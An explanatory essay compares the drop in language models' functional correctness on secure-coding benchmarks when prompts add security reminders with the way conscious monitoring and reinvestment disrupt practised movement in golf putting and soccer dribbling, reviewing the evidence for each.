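# Safety reminders and skilled performance: whether telling a language model to be careful disrupts it as conscious monitoring disrupts practised movement

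## The question and the terms it needs

People who attend to the steps of a well-practised movement often perform it worse than when they don't. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, seem to show a similar effect. When users tell them to write secure code, they have often produced more programs that don't work. The two effects may have a common cause. They may also have a similar remedy, since people get past the clumsy stage by practising until they no longer need to state the rule, and further training might do the same for a model. Either, both or neither of these ideas could be right.

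Golf putting is a clear example of the human case. In *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive* (2002), Beilock, Carr and colleagues had 21 experienced golfers putt at a square of red tape less than two metres away. In ordinary practice putts, the ball stopped an average of 15.1 cm from the target. When the golfers had to monitor their swing and say "stop" at the moment the club head came to rest, the average miss grew to 19.4 cm. When they listened for a particular tone while putting, it was 13.7 cm, so a second task did not by itself make their putting worse.

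*BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) found that 53.6% of the server programs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, worked as specified. That share fell to 45.5% when the request included one sentence about following security best practices. Newer models show much less of this effect. In October 2026, *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar sentence on four recent models, and the share of working programs changed by between −3.2 and +2.5 percentage points. Any explanation therefore has to account for a loss that is clear in some models and barely visible in others.

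### Models, prompts and agents

A language model continues a text one small piece at a time, and its output depends on its weights and its context. The weights are the numbers inside the model, often many billions, which training sets and which stay fixed while people use the model. The context is the text the model has to work from at the time of use. It includes the prompt, which is the text a user or developer supplies for the model to respond to. An instruction in the prompt affects only that request, whereas a change to the weights affects every request afterwards.

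A security reminder is a sentence or paragraph in the prompt that instructs the model to write secure code. A generic reminder doesn't mention any particular weakness. An oracle reminder lists the weaknesses that the hidden tests check for, which a real user could rarely do.

Many recent models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace becomes part of the context the model uses to write its answer, so a reminder can affect the final program indirectly, through what the model writes about security in the trace.

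A coding agent is a language model with tools. *SIA* (2026) separates the model from the scaffold, which is all the fixed parts around it. These are the system prompt, a standing text at the start of every call to the model, and ordinary code that carries out the model's requests to open files or run programs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent pursues a goal over many steps "with little to no human oversight". In the tests by Wu and colleagues, each agent received a software project with some of its code missing and a specification of what the missing code should do. It had up to 500 turns to write, build, run and test its work.

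Those turns make it harder to compare agents with models that answer once, because an agent that runs its own program can repair a fault before anyone grades it. An agent's graded work could therefore show only a small loss even if its first draft was disturbed more.

### How researchers grade a program

One of Vero and colleagues' tasks was a web calculator, which receives an arithmetic expression as text and returns its value. The shortest solution in Python passes the text to the built-in function `eval`, which runs any text as code. Given 3 + 4 − 2, it returns 5, but it will also run a command that a stranger sends instead of a sum, and the stranger can then control the server. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software vulnerability types, lists this as CWE-94, code injection.

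Functional tests send ordinary sums and check the answers. Security tests send attacks and check for signs of success, such as a file that only an executed command could have created. Qwen2.5 72B wrote the `eval` program when the prompt didn't mention security. When the prompt included security instructions, it wrote a longer program that parses the expression and allows only numbers, the four basic operations and negation. The longer program passed both the functional and the security tests.

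Over N tasks with one attempt at each, let F equal 1 for a task if the program passes every functional test and 0 otherwise, and let S equal 1 if it withstands every security test and 0 otherwise. Then:

functional correctness = (1/N) × the sum of F over all tasks

joint rate = (1/N) × the sum of F × S over all tasks

Programmers call a score from a single attempt pass@1. The joint rate counts only programs that both work and resist attack, so it can never exceed functional correctness. The share of secure programs is not a reliable measure of success by itself because, as Wu and colleagues point out, an attempt that implements nothing passes every security test. A reminder that made a model write only broken programs could therefore score well on this measure.

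The two rates can move in opposite directions. With the reminder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 89.1% to 87.6% in functional correctness but rose from 24.7% to 46.2% in the joint rate. The share of its working programs that were also secure, which is the joint rate divided by functional correctness, rose from about 28% to about 53%. A user who wants safe software would accept the small loss in functional correctness. But functional correctness is the rate to compare with the golfer's miss, because it measures whether the model still does what it could do before the reminder. The joint rate is more useful for deciding whether to include the reminder.

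### Practised procedures and stated rules

Moors (2016) observes in *Automaticity* that, in everyday speech, people call behaviour automatic when it seems to run by itself while the mind is elsewhere, when they cannot stop it, or when it happens fast. Psychologists have turned these impressions into separate features: a process may need little attention, take little time, escape control, or go on without consciousness. Moors reviews evidence that a process can have some of these features without the others, and recommends saying which one is meant. In the study of skill the relevant feature is attention, so automaticity here means the state of a practised skill that runs with little attention to its steps. A good typist's typing is automatic in this sense, even though the typist controls it and can stop at will.

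*Documenting and analyzing pre-reflective self-consciousness underlying ongoing performance optimization in elite athletes* (Terrien, Huet and colleagues, 2024) summarises the traditional three-stage account of how a skill reaches that state. A beginner relies on explicit knowledge and moves inaccurately. With practice the movement steadies, though the person still attends to its details. Finally the person performs the skill with little or no conscious attention. According to Beilock and colleagues, a beginner holds the steps as separate items in working memory, the small store of things one can keep in mind at once, and attends to them one by one. Practice builds a procedure that operates largely outside working memory. A performer can return to controlling such a movement with explicit rules, which the psychologist Rich Masters called reinvestment. Terrien and colleagues side with critics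 of the traditional account. They think experts remain aware of what they are doing, and that too much automaticity leaves an athlete less able to adapt.

Philosophers draw a related distinction, which Gilbert Ryle made famous in 1949, between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. In a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, an instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a learner that this is a way the learner could swim too. The learner now knows a fact about how to swim but may still be unable to do it.

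Evidence from brain injury seems to support a division between skill and factual knowledge. After surgery, a patient known as HM could form no new memories of facts, yet he improved over ten trials at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. Some philosophers read this as proof that skill and factual knowledge depend on different systems. Others reply that HM could do the task only after someone had told him again what it was, so factual knowledge played a part in his performance. The dispute is still open, but the comparison with models does not depend on its outcome, because it needs only the observation that a person can know the rule without having the procedure.

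Something similar holds for language models. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports that models can identify vulnerabilities in code they have just produced, and that in some cases a model added a comment to its own program marking it as highly insecure. The models could give the relevant rule in response to a suitable question, but still wrote programs that broke it. It is unclear how far the parallel goes, because training stores everything a model can do in the same kind of numbers, and behaviour like this cannot show whether rule and procedure are separate inside the model.

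### Three claims that need separate evidence

The comparison between golfer and model bundles together three claims:

Claim 1: Security reminders lower functional correctness.

Claim 2: They lower it by interfering with a practised routine, as attention to the swing interferes with an expert's putt.

Claim 3: Internalisation, which means training a model to behave without an instruction as it would have behaved with it, removes the loss.

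Reminders could lower functional correctness without interfering with any routine. The secure calculator is longer than the `eval` program, so it has more places for mistakes. Vero and colleagues found that working secure programs were about 5% longer on average than working insecure ones, and about 15% longer for the calculator. If a model makes mistakes at a constant rate per line, a reminder that makes it write more lines will also cause more failures. Similarly, a golfer misses by more when putting from three metres than from one, even though the extra distance hasn't disturbed the swing.

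Successful training would not show that interference had caused the loss, either. Suppose the whole loss occurs because secure programs are harder to write. Training the model on many secure, working programs would make it better at writing them, and the loss would shrink or vanish. This would look just like a skill becoming automatic, even though there had been no interference to remove. Internalisation would therefore support the human explanation only with further evidence, such as a sign that the training helped because the instruction was no longer in the context.

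The remedy could also fail even if the human explanation were correct. In context distillation, for example, a model without the instruction learns to match the outputs of a model that has it. If the instruction disrupts the model that has it, some of those outputs will be broken programs, and the model trained on them will learn to write broken programs too.

### Disruption and trade-off

Much of the argument depends on what the reminder changes. Disruption means doing the same task worse, while a trade-off here means attempting a harder task and scoring lower on the original part because of the addition. The golf experiment isolates disruption fairly well, because distance and target stayed the same and only the object of attention changed. Experiments with reminders change the task itself, because the model has to resist attack as well as satisfy the same specification.

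A case from *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) shows that it can be hard to tell a disrupted routine from a harder task done badly. When models were given relevant security material, such as CWE records, alongside the task, security improved and functional correctness fell. In one task the program had to accept a list of languages in a standard format. Four of the five programs written with the added material rejected valid lists such as "en-US, en; q=0.9". They passed the security test but failed the functional one. The fault was an over-strict check, and security advice commonly recommends checking input strictly. This looks more like a harder task done badly than a disrupted routine, although one could also say that the security material spoiled a job the model would otherwise have done properly.

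*Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (2026) includes tasks whose stated requirements conflict with secure practice, and prompting for security helped least on those tasks. A program that follows the reminder in such a task may have to violate the specification, so failing the functional tests doesn't show that the model has lost skill. Wu and colleagues ruled out this conflict in their benchmark by confirming that every task has a reference solution that passes both the functional and the security tests. A program that works and is secure may still be harder to write than one that works but is insecure.

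The location of the errors helps distinguish a trade-off from disruption. If they cluster in the checks that a model adds after a reminder, a trade-off is the natural explanation. Disruption becomes more plausible if they appear in parts that secure and insecure versions share, such as the format of a reply or the command that starts the server. Even then it is not certain, because errors can occur anywhere in a longer, more complex program.

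The word "conscious" applies here only to people, who can report that they were watching the swing of the club. The question does not require a language model to be conscious. The word "attention" can also mislead, because engineers use it for a numerical operation that determines how much each earlier piece of text influences the next one, and this has no settled relation to a golfer's attention. For a model, interference need only mean that text about security in the context makes the model worse at the parts of the program it could already write, and one can test for that by running the programs.

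## Reinvestment theory: explicit rules returning to a practised skill

Some tennis players double-fault on match point, and some golfers miss putts they would nearly always hole in practice. Masters (1992), in *Implicit knowledge, stress and skill failure*, proposed that such players have gone back to the rules they learned as beginners. Reinvestment theory, which grew out of this proposal, is narrower than the everyday idea that thinking about a movement spoils it, because it holds that the damage comes from explicit knowledge, meaning facts and rules about the movement that the performer can put into words. A person who has no such knowledge should not fail in this way.

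### From rule to routine and back

A beginner at golf might learn to place the ball in line with the inside of the left ankle and to point the left index finger down the shaft. With practice, the golfer needs these rules less. Here Masters drew on Neves and Anderson's idea that practice combines separate steps into larger units, so that one command triggers what used to take several. By then the golfer no longer uses the rules but may still remember them.

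Then something prompts the golfer to control the movement consciously. Masters studied the effect of pressure, which leads a person who badly wants to do well to start watching how the movement is going. Klämpfl, Lobinger and Raab (2013), in *Reinvestment*, list other triggers from later work by Masters and his colleague Maxwell, including injury, new equipment and an unexpected result. Whatever the trigger, the golfer recalls the old rules into working memory and uses them to control the swing. Masters and Maxwell's 2004 definition, which appears in the University of Derby's *Theory of reinvestment*, covers only this use of rules to control the mechanics of a movement, so a golfer who feels the wrists turn and does nothing about it has paid attention to the movement without reinvesting.

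Applying a rule about the wrists makes the golfer control them as a separate step again. Masters suggested that the fused unit breaks up into the smaller pieces a beginner works with, and that each extra command adds a chance of error. Applying a rule should therefore disrupt a complicated movement more than a simple one.

Oldham (2001), in *Factors affecting the conscious control of movement*, gives a reason why even correct rules might control a movement badly. In two experiments, people had to produce a set force and say when something had disturbed the task. They corrected small disturbances fairly accurately without being able to report them. If putting depends on corrections like these, no rule a golfer can state will include them.

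In *Changes in putting kinematics associated with choking and excelling under pressure*, downswing size was less closely related to putt length in golfers who did badly under pressure than in those who did well. Drawing golfers' attention to their own technique has similar effects. This similarity gives some support to the view that pressure turns attention inward, but it can't show that the golfers were following rules, because paying attention to the swing might be enough to disturb it.

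### The putting experiment

For a skill to break down, the performer must try to control the movement and must have rules to control it with. Masters reasoned that someone who had learned to putt without forming any rules would not break down in this way, even if they were as anxious as anyone else and as keen to control the putt.

He randomly split 40 novice putters into five groups of eight. They putted up a slope at a standard hole 1.5 metres away, 100 times a day for four days of practice and another 100 times on the fifth day.

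| Group | Practice, days 1–4 | Test, day 5 | Putts holed, day 4 to day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Coaching instructions | Pressure | Slight fall |
| Letters, with pressure | Random letters while putting | Pressure, no letters | Rise |
| Letters, without pressure | Random letters while putting | No pressure, no letters | Rise |
| Self-taught, with pressure | No instructions or letters | Pressure | Slight fall |
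| Self-taught, without pressure | No instructions or letters | No pressure | Rise |

The letter task was meant to stop learners from forming rules. They had to call out a random letter each time a metronome clicked, at first every 1.5 seconds and later every second. Choosing letters that follow no pattern takes up working memory, which leaves little for noticing that a putt went left and working out why. After the last session, all the learners wrote down what they had found important for a good putt, and Masters counted the technical rules. The instructed learners listed the most and the two letter groups the fewest. The self-taught learners, who had formed rules on their own, fell in between.

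To create pressure, Masters told participants that their £12 fee could rise to £15 or drop to £1, depending on an expert's opinion of their putting. A man in a golf pullover, supposedly a former British Open player, then came in and went behind a one-way mirror. He could leave by a hidden exit while a recording of his coughs played. Everyone received £12 in the end. In the groups under pressure, heart rates rose by three or four beats a minute and anxiety scores also rose.

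The two groups whose scores fell differed reliably from the three whose scores rose (p = .001). But neither fall was reliable on its own, and Masters described the results as "trends rather than statistically significant effects". The difference between the groups is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the three improving groups were under no pressure and the third had just stopped doing the letter task. No group practised with instructions and then putted without pressure on the final day, so we can't tell how instructed learners would have done in calm conditions.

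Another difficulty is that the theory is about experts, but the people in this first test were still learning. Masters argued that 400 repetitions of the same putt would have made it at least partly automatic, which is plausible. But by the fourth day they were holing about 42% of their putts, whereas good golfers in an earlier study he cites holed 78% from the same distance, though without his slope.

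### Did the letters explain the result?

People who have practised two tasks at once will probably do better when they can drop one of them. That alone may explain why the group that practised with letters improved under pressure. Masters could partly check this against the other letter group, which also dropped the letters on the last day but faced no pressure. The two groups improved by about the same amount, so pressure does not seem to have impaired the first group's performance. With eight people in each group, though, a moderate impairment could easily have gone unnoticed.

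Mullen, Hardy and Jones (1996), in *Knowledge and conscious control of motor actions under stress*, repeated the experiment with an extra group that had to keep calling out letters under pressure. They expected this group to do as badly as the instructed group, which would have counted against Masters's theory. Instead, both letter groups kept improving and the instructed group did not.

Bright and Freedman (1998), in *Differences between implicit and explicit acquisition of a complex motor skill*, came to the opposite conclusion and found no sign that anxiety affected the two kinds of learning differently. Their letter group improved in the final session if it could stop calling out letters, but did not improve significantly if it had to continue. In a second experiment, which Oldham describes, two groups practised with letters at different speeds and then putted without them. The group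 with the faster letters putted worse during practice but overtook the other group once the letters stopped, so dropping a harder second task evidently brought a larger gain.

Oldham thought that the amount of practice might reconcile the two replications. Mullen and colleagues gave their learners 400 practice putts over four days, as Masters did, whereas Bright and Freedman gave theirs 160 in one day. By the end of practice, instructed learners were holing close to 40% of their putts in Mullen and colleagues' study and no more than 25% in Bright and Freedman's. Oldham argued that calling out letters is still very demanding after only 160 putts, so dropping it helps a great deal. Instructed learners at that stage are also still using their rules to putt, so they can hardly return to them.

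Oldham's first attempt to test this failed because the participants didn't become anxious enough, but a second experiment supported the explanation. Mullen, Hardy and Oldham (2007) then revisited both designs in *Implicit and explicit control of motor actions*. They put 32 learners under pressure at two points during practice and again found that skills acquired in the implicit conditions held up. This is encouraging for the theory, but the groups were small, and Mullen and Hardy worked on both favourable replications, while Bright and Freedman, who disagreed, were a separate team.

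Even the favourable results don't quite match the theory. The instructed learners in the 1996 study and in Bright and Freedman's stopped improving under pressure, but they didn't become significantly worse, as a breakdown would require. The rule counts don't fit well either. According to Oldham, the letter groups in the 1996 study listed an average of 2.75 rules, or 4.88 in the group that continued with the letters under pressure, compared with about one in Masters's experiment. The group with nearly five rules still improved. Perhaps the researchers counted rules differently, as Oldham suspects. If they didn't, it is hard to see how a lack of rules could have protected that group.

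Eysenck and Calvo's processing efficiency theory could also explain the protection. It holds that worry takes up working memory and leaves less for the task, so a skill that needs little working memory would survive pressure whether or not the performer knew any rules. Mullen (2000), in *State anxiety, conscious processing and motor performance*, tried to separate the two accounts by having skilled golfers putt while thinking about things that were either relevant or irrelevant to the putt. One study partly supported reinvestment. In the next, the scores fitted processing efficiency better, although Mullen could not rule out reinvestment.

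### Learning without rules

The remedy that follows most directly from the theory is implicit motor learning, which means learning a movement without acquiring rules about it. Implicit learners are protected because they have no explicit rules to bring back. Practising until a skill becomes automatic is different, because it makes rules unnecessary but leaves them in memory. An expert who learned from a coach is therefore still at risk after many thousands of putts. Internalisation removes an instruction from a language model's context, but the model may still be able to state the rule when asked. In that respect it would resemble the coached expert more than the implicit learner.

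The word "implicit" adds to the confusion. *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning* notes that its meaning varies between fields, and that in sports psychology it often refers to learning that requires little attention. A skill might require little attention even if the person can state many rules about it. According to reinvestment theory, only the absence of rules protects the skill, whereas on the processing efficiency account, low demand on working memory would be enough.

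Calling out random letters is impractical as a teaching method. It held back learners' putting during practice, and Masters doubted that many 13-year-olds would do it in time to a metronome in front of their friends. Researchers have since developed methods that a coach could use. In few-error practice, learners start with putts so short that they rarely miss, then gradually move back. Because they rarely miss, they have little reason to test theories about what went wrong, so they form fewer rules.

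Coaches can also replace several rules with an analogy. A tennis coach teaching topspin might tell a learner to sweep the racket up the long side of an imaginary right-angled triangle, without mentioning the angle of the wrist or the path of the elbow. Masters taught the topspin forehand by analogy. An analogy gives the player one image instead of a list of parts to control separately. It doesn't remove explicit knowledge completely, because the player can still recall the analogy and try to obey it under pressure.

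Another approach is to hide the result of each attempt, since learners who can't see where the ball went can't use it to work out rules. *The role of working memory in motor learning and performance* describes three experiments in which people learned with or without this feedback. The results support a model in which people can acquire a skill separately from the knowledge they can state about it, and only that knowledge depends on working memory. This contradicts the older view that every skill has to begin as a set of rules. The remedy works only if that view is wrong, because otherwise there would be no implicit learners to protect.

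Some educators already recommend implicit learning. El-Kishawi, Khalaf and Winning (2021), in *Understanding Motor Skill Learning as Related to Dentistry*, suggest that dental students who learn implicitly on simulators may perform more reliably when they treat patients, but they call for further research into how to teach them. The putting studies offer some support for this suggestion, but it remains uncertain how much of the benefit comes from having fewer rules. Learners who practise while doing a second task also progress more slowly.

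### Who reinvests

If reinvestment causes failures under pressure, people who are more inclined to reinvest should fail more often. To build a first questionnaire for testing this, Masters gave 144 students 75 questions from existing personality scales and kept 20 that seemed to belong together. Several of the 20 had little to do with movement, such as one asking whether people think about ways of getting back at those who have angered them.

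Early tests of the Reinvestment Scale gave mixed results. Masters trained people with high and low scores to move a ring along a bent copper rod without touching it, then told them that each touch would cost them money. Both groups slowed down, but neither made significantly more contacts. He thought the task might be too simple for rules to do much harm. Among 14 of the learners who had putted under pressure in his main experiment, higher scores correlated with a greater loss of performance (r = .59). Club presidents and captains also rated 24 university squash and tennis players on their tendency to fail under pressure, and these ratings correlated with the players' scores (r = .64). Both correlations are strong but come from small samples, and the second relies on other people's impressions of the players.

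The later Movement Specific Reinvestment Scale asks only about movement. Runswick and Roebuck (2024), in *The effects of internal representations on performance and fluidity*, describe its ten statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). It has two dimensions:

- Conscious motor processing is the tendency to control one's movements consciously. A typical statement is about noticing how one's body works during a movement.
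- Movement self-consciousness is concern about how one's movements look, as in "I am concerned about my style of moving".

Conscious motor processing is closer to the cause the theory proposes. A person can worry about looking clumsy without applying any rule, although the worry might lead them to apply one. The scale measures a general tendency, so, as Klämpfl and colleagues point out, a researcher cannot tell from a high score whether someone reinvested on a particular occasion.

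Runswick and Roebuck add that the score should predict how well people perform a learned movement under pressure, not how well they learn it. Some evidence fits this. Franks, Reis and colleagues (2024), in *A qualitative approach to explore the cognitive processes*, cite putting studies in which people with high scores listed more rules and were more likely to putt badly when filmed. They also cite a study in which physiotherapists and physiotherapy students had the highest scores among several health professions. People who study movement for work may score highly for that reason, without being more likely to fail under pressure.

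Without pressure there is less reason to expect an effect. Runswick and Roebuck had 159 people steer a cursor around obstacles with their less skilled hand, before and after practice, and did not try to put them under pressure. The main associations they report involve a different questionnaire, on how people experience their thoughts. Those who tended to think in words had higher reinvestment scores and, after practice, moved the cursor less smoothly. These results suggest a possible connection between inner speech and conscious control, but they are not direct evidence that reinvestment disrupted the movement.

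### The yips

Golfers with the yips make involuntary movements as they putt, usually a twist or jerk of the wrist and lower arm just before the club meets the ball. Estimates of how many golfers have them range from 28% to 48%. Reinvestment seems a natural explanation, but conscious control might be a result of the yips rather than their cause. A cricketer with the yips recalled wondering, at the top of his run-up, how to let go of the ball, and then finding it stuck in his hand. Such reports are hard to interpret because anyone whose arm had started to jerk would probably begin to think about it.

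Klämpfl and colleagues tested whether reinvestment causes the yips in 19 affected golfers, who putted from one metre with only their dominant arm. In one condition the golfers had to say where their lower arm had been when a tone sounded, which directed attention to the movement. In the other they had to say whether the tone was high or low. They were right 78% of the time about the arm and 97% of the time about the tone, so they seem to have attended to what they were told to. If reinvestment caused the yips, they should have putted better when judging tones. But the number of putts they holed didn't differ reliably between conditions, and neither did how much the putter's rotation varied at impact. Their reinvestment scores didn't predict these measures either.

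The researchers calculated afterwards that the comparison had a statistical power of only 7.4%, or a 7.4% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they observed. Power calculated this way is always low when the observed effect is close to zero, so the figure is a weaker criticism of the study than it seems. They had chosen the sample size to detect a large effect, like the one in an earlier study of unaffected golfers, so the result is evidence against an effect that large but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

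The golfers also had little experience of putting with one arm, averaging 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 4, so they may not have had much of a one-armed routine for rules to disturb. The experiment did not deliberately put them under pressure, but this matters less for the yips than for other failures, because golfers can get the yips in ordinary practice.

Klämpfl and colleagues think the yips may instead be a conditioned reaction, a response the golfer has unintentionally learned to make in a particular situation. They cite an observation that the jerk disappeared when golfers swung the putter without a ball. A golfer would know the same rules with or without a ball, which favours their explanation. But without a ball there is also no putt to miss, so the golfer has less reason to try to control the swing.

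## Skilled and novice performers told to attend to their movements

Experimenters can test the effect of attention more directly by giving experts and beginners the same instruction about what to attend to, and having them respond in a way that shows they did. Reinvestment questionnaires show what people tend to do, and pressure can change several things about a performer at once. If the instruction harms performance because it is one more thing to do, both groups should get worse. If it harms performance by disrupting a practised routine, only the experts should get worse.

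### Dribbling with the stronger and the weaker foot

In the golf experiment, Beilock and colleagues had each golfer make 20 putts under each instruction and varied the order from golfer to golfer. The tones were harmless, and this can't be because the golfers ignored them, since they followed each instruction on about 97% of putts.

The second task was listening for a tone, which avoids a possible problem with earlier studies. In those studies, hockey and soccer players identified shapes on a screen while they moved through a slalom course. This made novices perform worse and barely affected experienced players. But novices spend much of their time looking down at the puck or ball, so the screen may have competed for their vision rather than their attention in general.

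All the golfers were experienced, so the putting results could not show how the same instructions affect beginners. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with ten experienced soccer players and ten novices, all right-footed. The experienced players had averaged 13 years of competitive soccer and the novices about one year of organised play. Both groups dribbled a ball as fast as they could around six cones set 1.5 metres apart, using only the foot the experimenter named.

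In the skill-focused condition, a tone sounded at a random moment in each six-second period, and players said whether the inside or the outside of the foot had just touched the ball. In the other condition, they listened to a list of words and repeated the word "thorn" whenever they heard it. The table gives the average time in seconds to finish the course.

| Players and foot | Practice runs | Attending to the foot | Listening for "thorn" |
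|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, right | 6.85 | 8.38 | 6.55 |
| Experienced, left | 7.93 | 7.01 | 8.21 |
| Novice, right | 10.26 | 8.81 | 9.70 |
| Novice, left | 11.02 | 9.30 | 10.47 |

Attending to the foot made the experienced players about 1.5 seconds slower with the right foot, which brought them close to the novices' time. With the left foot, they were about 0.9 seconds faster. Novices were faster with either foot when they attended to it than when they listened for the word.

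The comparison between the two feet is the most convincing part of the study. Experts and novices differ in many ways besides automaticity, including fitness, confidence and how seriously they take a soccer experiment. Comparing the experienced players' left and right feet avoids this problem, because the same people followed the same instructions on the same day. If an instruction had merely annoyed or confused them, it would probably have affected their dribbling with both feet, not just the right.

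However, each average comes from only ten people making two runs, and an experienced player heard only two or three tones over the two runs. The practice runs always came first, so some of the novices' improvement over practice may have come from warming up. Comparing the two attention conditions avoids this problem because their order varied. In that comparison, attending to the foot gave the novices only a moderate advantage (d = 0.56 for the right foot, where d is the difference measured in standard deviations). The corresponding loss for the experienced players was much larger (d = 1.62).

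Oddly, when the experienced players attended to their feet, they were slower with the right foot than with the left. If attention only returned a practised movement to an earlier stage of learning, the better foot might lose its advantage but would not obviously become the worse one. Perhaps these players were used to controlling the left foot deliberately and had little practice controlling the right that way. With ten players, the difference may also be due to chance.

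### A prediction that can fail

The theory behind these experiments predicts that attention to the steps of a movement harms skilled performance and may help unskilled performance. It also predicts that an unrelated task harms unskilled performance but leaves skilled performance more or less intact. It doesn't require the unrelated task to improve anything, and the experienced golfers did not putt reliably better with the tones than in practice.

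The prediction that one demand impairs experts and another impairs novices is much easier to prove wrong than the prediction that thinking about a movement makes it worse. Any extra demand might slow people down, but that alone can't explain why experts and novices are impaired by different demands. The prediction also applies to each movement separately, so someone can be an expert with one foot and closer to a novice with the other. Language models can be tested similarly, since a reminder that disrupts a routine should do the most damage on tasks the model already performs well.

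Telling beginners to attend to their movements may help simply by keeping their attention on steps they have to think about anyway. *Dimensions of Movement Specific Reinvestment in Practice of a Golf Putting Task* suggests that novices who consciously control the stroke may also keep testing ideas about the force of the putt or the angle of the putter. Their strokes vary more at first, but they may find out sooner what works.

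Some researchers dispute that beginners benefit from attending to their movements. Gabriele Wulf and colleagues had found that learners on a ski simulator and a balance board did better when they attended to the effects of their movements than when they attended to their bodies. Beilock and colleagues acknowledged the conflict and pointed out that they had measured immediate performance rather than learning. Telling a novice to attend to movement could improve their dribbling that day and still be a poor way to teach the skill.

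The harm may not keep rising with skill, either. In the University of Michigan's *Overthinking and motor skills*, the researcher Kristin Flegal describes evidence that golfers of middling ability putt worse after describing the skill in words. Novices appear to be safe because they have little skill to lose. Flegal thinks the very best golfers would probably be safe too. If this conjecture is right, the harm would rise with skill and then fall again, which the basic prediction doesn't allow for.

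### Too much attention to the task, or too little

DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues (2011) use "choking" to mean performing worse than one's ability when success matters. Two kinds of theory explain it, and they give attention nearly opposite roles. According to explicit monitoring theories, which include reinvestment, pressure makes people attend too closely to the steps of the task. According to distraction theories, pressure causes worries that take attention away from the task.

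Beilock and Carr tested these accounts against each other in 2001. *When Performance Fails* (Beilock, 2003) reprints those experiments and builds on them. They varied how people practised before being put under pressure, rather than telling golfers to attend to a step of the movement. Practising while distracted should help people cope with pressure if choking comes from distraction, whereas practising while self-conscious should help if it comes from self-monitoring.

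The researchers had 54 novices practise 270 golf putts each. A third of them practised normally. Another third practised while listening to recorded words and repeating the word "cognition" whenever they heard it. The rest practised in front of a video camera, believing that golf teachers and coaches would study the film.

All of them then made 18 ordinary putts and 18 under pressure. For the pressure putts, the experimenter offered each participant $5 to improve their accuracy by 20% and said that a partner had already done so. If the participant failed, neither of them would get the money. The three groups were about equally accurate in the ordinary putts. Under pressure, the normal and distracted groups became reliably worse, while the filmed group became slightly better (p < .09).

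A second experiment with 32 novices added a pressure test early in practice, after 27 putts. At that stage, both the filmed and the distracted learners putted better under pressure. After another 225 practice putts, the distracted group putted worse under pressure, while the filmed group still putted better. Explicit monitoring predicts this pattern, because attention to the steps should help until the skill becomes automatic. But the prospect of money may also have made the beginners try harder, which might be enough to improve their putting at that early stage.

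Neither experiment measured what the learners attended to. The camera may have taught people to cope with watching their own swing, as Beilock and Carr believed, or it may just have got them used to the thought of being judged. Listening for a word is also rather poor practice for worrying about a partner's $5. The failure of distraction training is therefore weaker evidence against distraction theory than it first appears.

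In 1997, Lewis and Linder had people putt under pressure while counting backwards from 100, and the counting reduced choking. This result is harder to explain if pressure harms putting by taking attention away from it, because a second demand on attention should then have made the choking worse.

Mental arithmetic gives different results. Some of Beilock and Carr's participants learned to judge sums such as A + 2 = C, in which 2 is the number of letters to count forward from A. None of the training groups choked on these. Beilock suspected that the task used too little working memory for distraction to disrupt it and turned to modular arithmetic, which can demand far more. To check whether 51 ≡ 19 (mod 4), one subtracts 19 from 51 and divides by 4. The statement is true because the result, 8, is a whole number. Problems are harder when they have larger numbers and require borrowing in the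 subtraction.

In four experiments, Beilock found that pressure reduced accuracy only on hard problems that people had not practised much. In the last experiment, participants saw some problems once or twice and others 50 times, and pressure did not reduce accuracy on the heavily practised ones. Distraction explains this well, because solving a new problem requires keeping intermediate results in mind, and worry uses some of the same working memory. After seeing a problem 50 times, a person can remember the answer.

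Which account works better therefore seems to depend on the kind of task. Practised putting suffers when people watch it too closely, while difficult unpractised arithmetic suffers when something else occupies working memory. Practice makes the putting stroke automatic, but practice at a particular sum stores its answer, which has no hidden steps for attention to disturb. Beilock and Carr asked whether a practised mental skill with many steps, such as programming, would behave like putting, but they didn't test it.

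The kind of pressure may also matter. *Pressure in the spotlight* describes how DeCaro and colleagues separated monitoring pressure, which comes from being watched, from outcome pressure, which comes from what depends on the result. They hoped this would explain why pressure sometimes draws attention towards a task and sometimes away from it. The distinction does not fit easily with the putting experiments, where the pressure came mostly from money but the results supported the explicit monitoring account.

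Even in sport and music, researchers have not agreed that explicit monitoring explains why skilled performance fails under pressure. *Facing the fear*, a review of pressure training for musicians, notes that researchers have increasingly proposed and studied distraction accounts over the past decade. In the newer versions, anxiety draws attention to signs of threat and away from information the performer needs. For example, a pianist who listens for coughs in the audience may miss an entry without having tried to consciously control their movements.

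### How much do experts think?

If practised movements run without attention, experts should remember little about them afterwards. Beilock and Carr tested this by asking 36 experienced golfers and 36 novices to write down the steps of a typical putt and, later, the steps of the putt they had just made. With an ordinary putter, the experienced golfers listed an average of 8.8 steps for a typical putt and 7.1 for their last one, while the novices listed 6.7 and 9.3.

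Some of the experienced golfers used an S-shaped, strangely weighted putter. They were less accurate than the experienced golfers with ordinary putters, and they remembered 11.9 steps of their last putt on average. Beilock and Carr concluded that the odd putter had forced these golfers to attend to a stroke they would normally have made without attending to it.

In *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson doubt that these written accounts captured what the golfers were thinking. The instructions asked the golfers to describe the putt so that a friend could reproduce it, which calls for explanation more than recall. The golfers also wrote after a delay and could have filled gaps from their general knowledge of golf.

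In their own study, 26 skilled golfers (average handicap about 4) and 26 less skilled ones (about 23; lower is better) thought aloud while putting from about one and two metres. The skilled golfers voiced more thoughts overall. Both groups voiced more when the putt was longer and when they putted under stress from a new position. The groups did not differ significantly in how many thoughts they voiced about the mechanics of the stroke.

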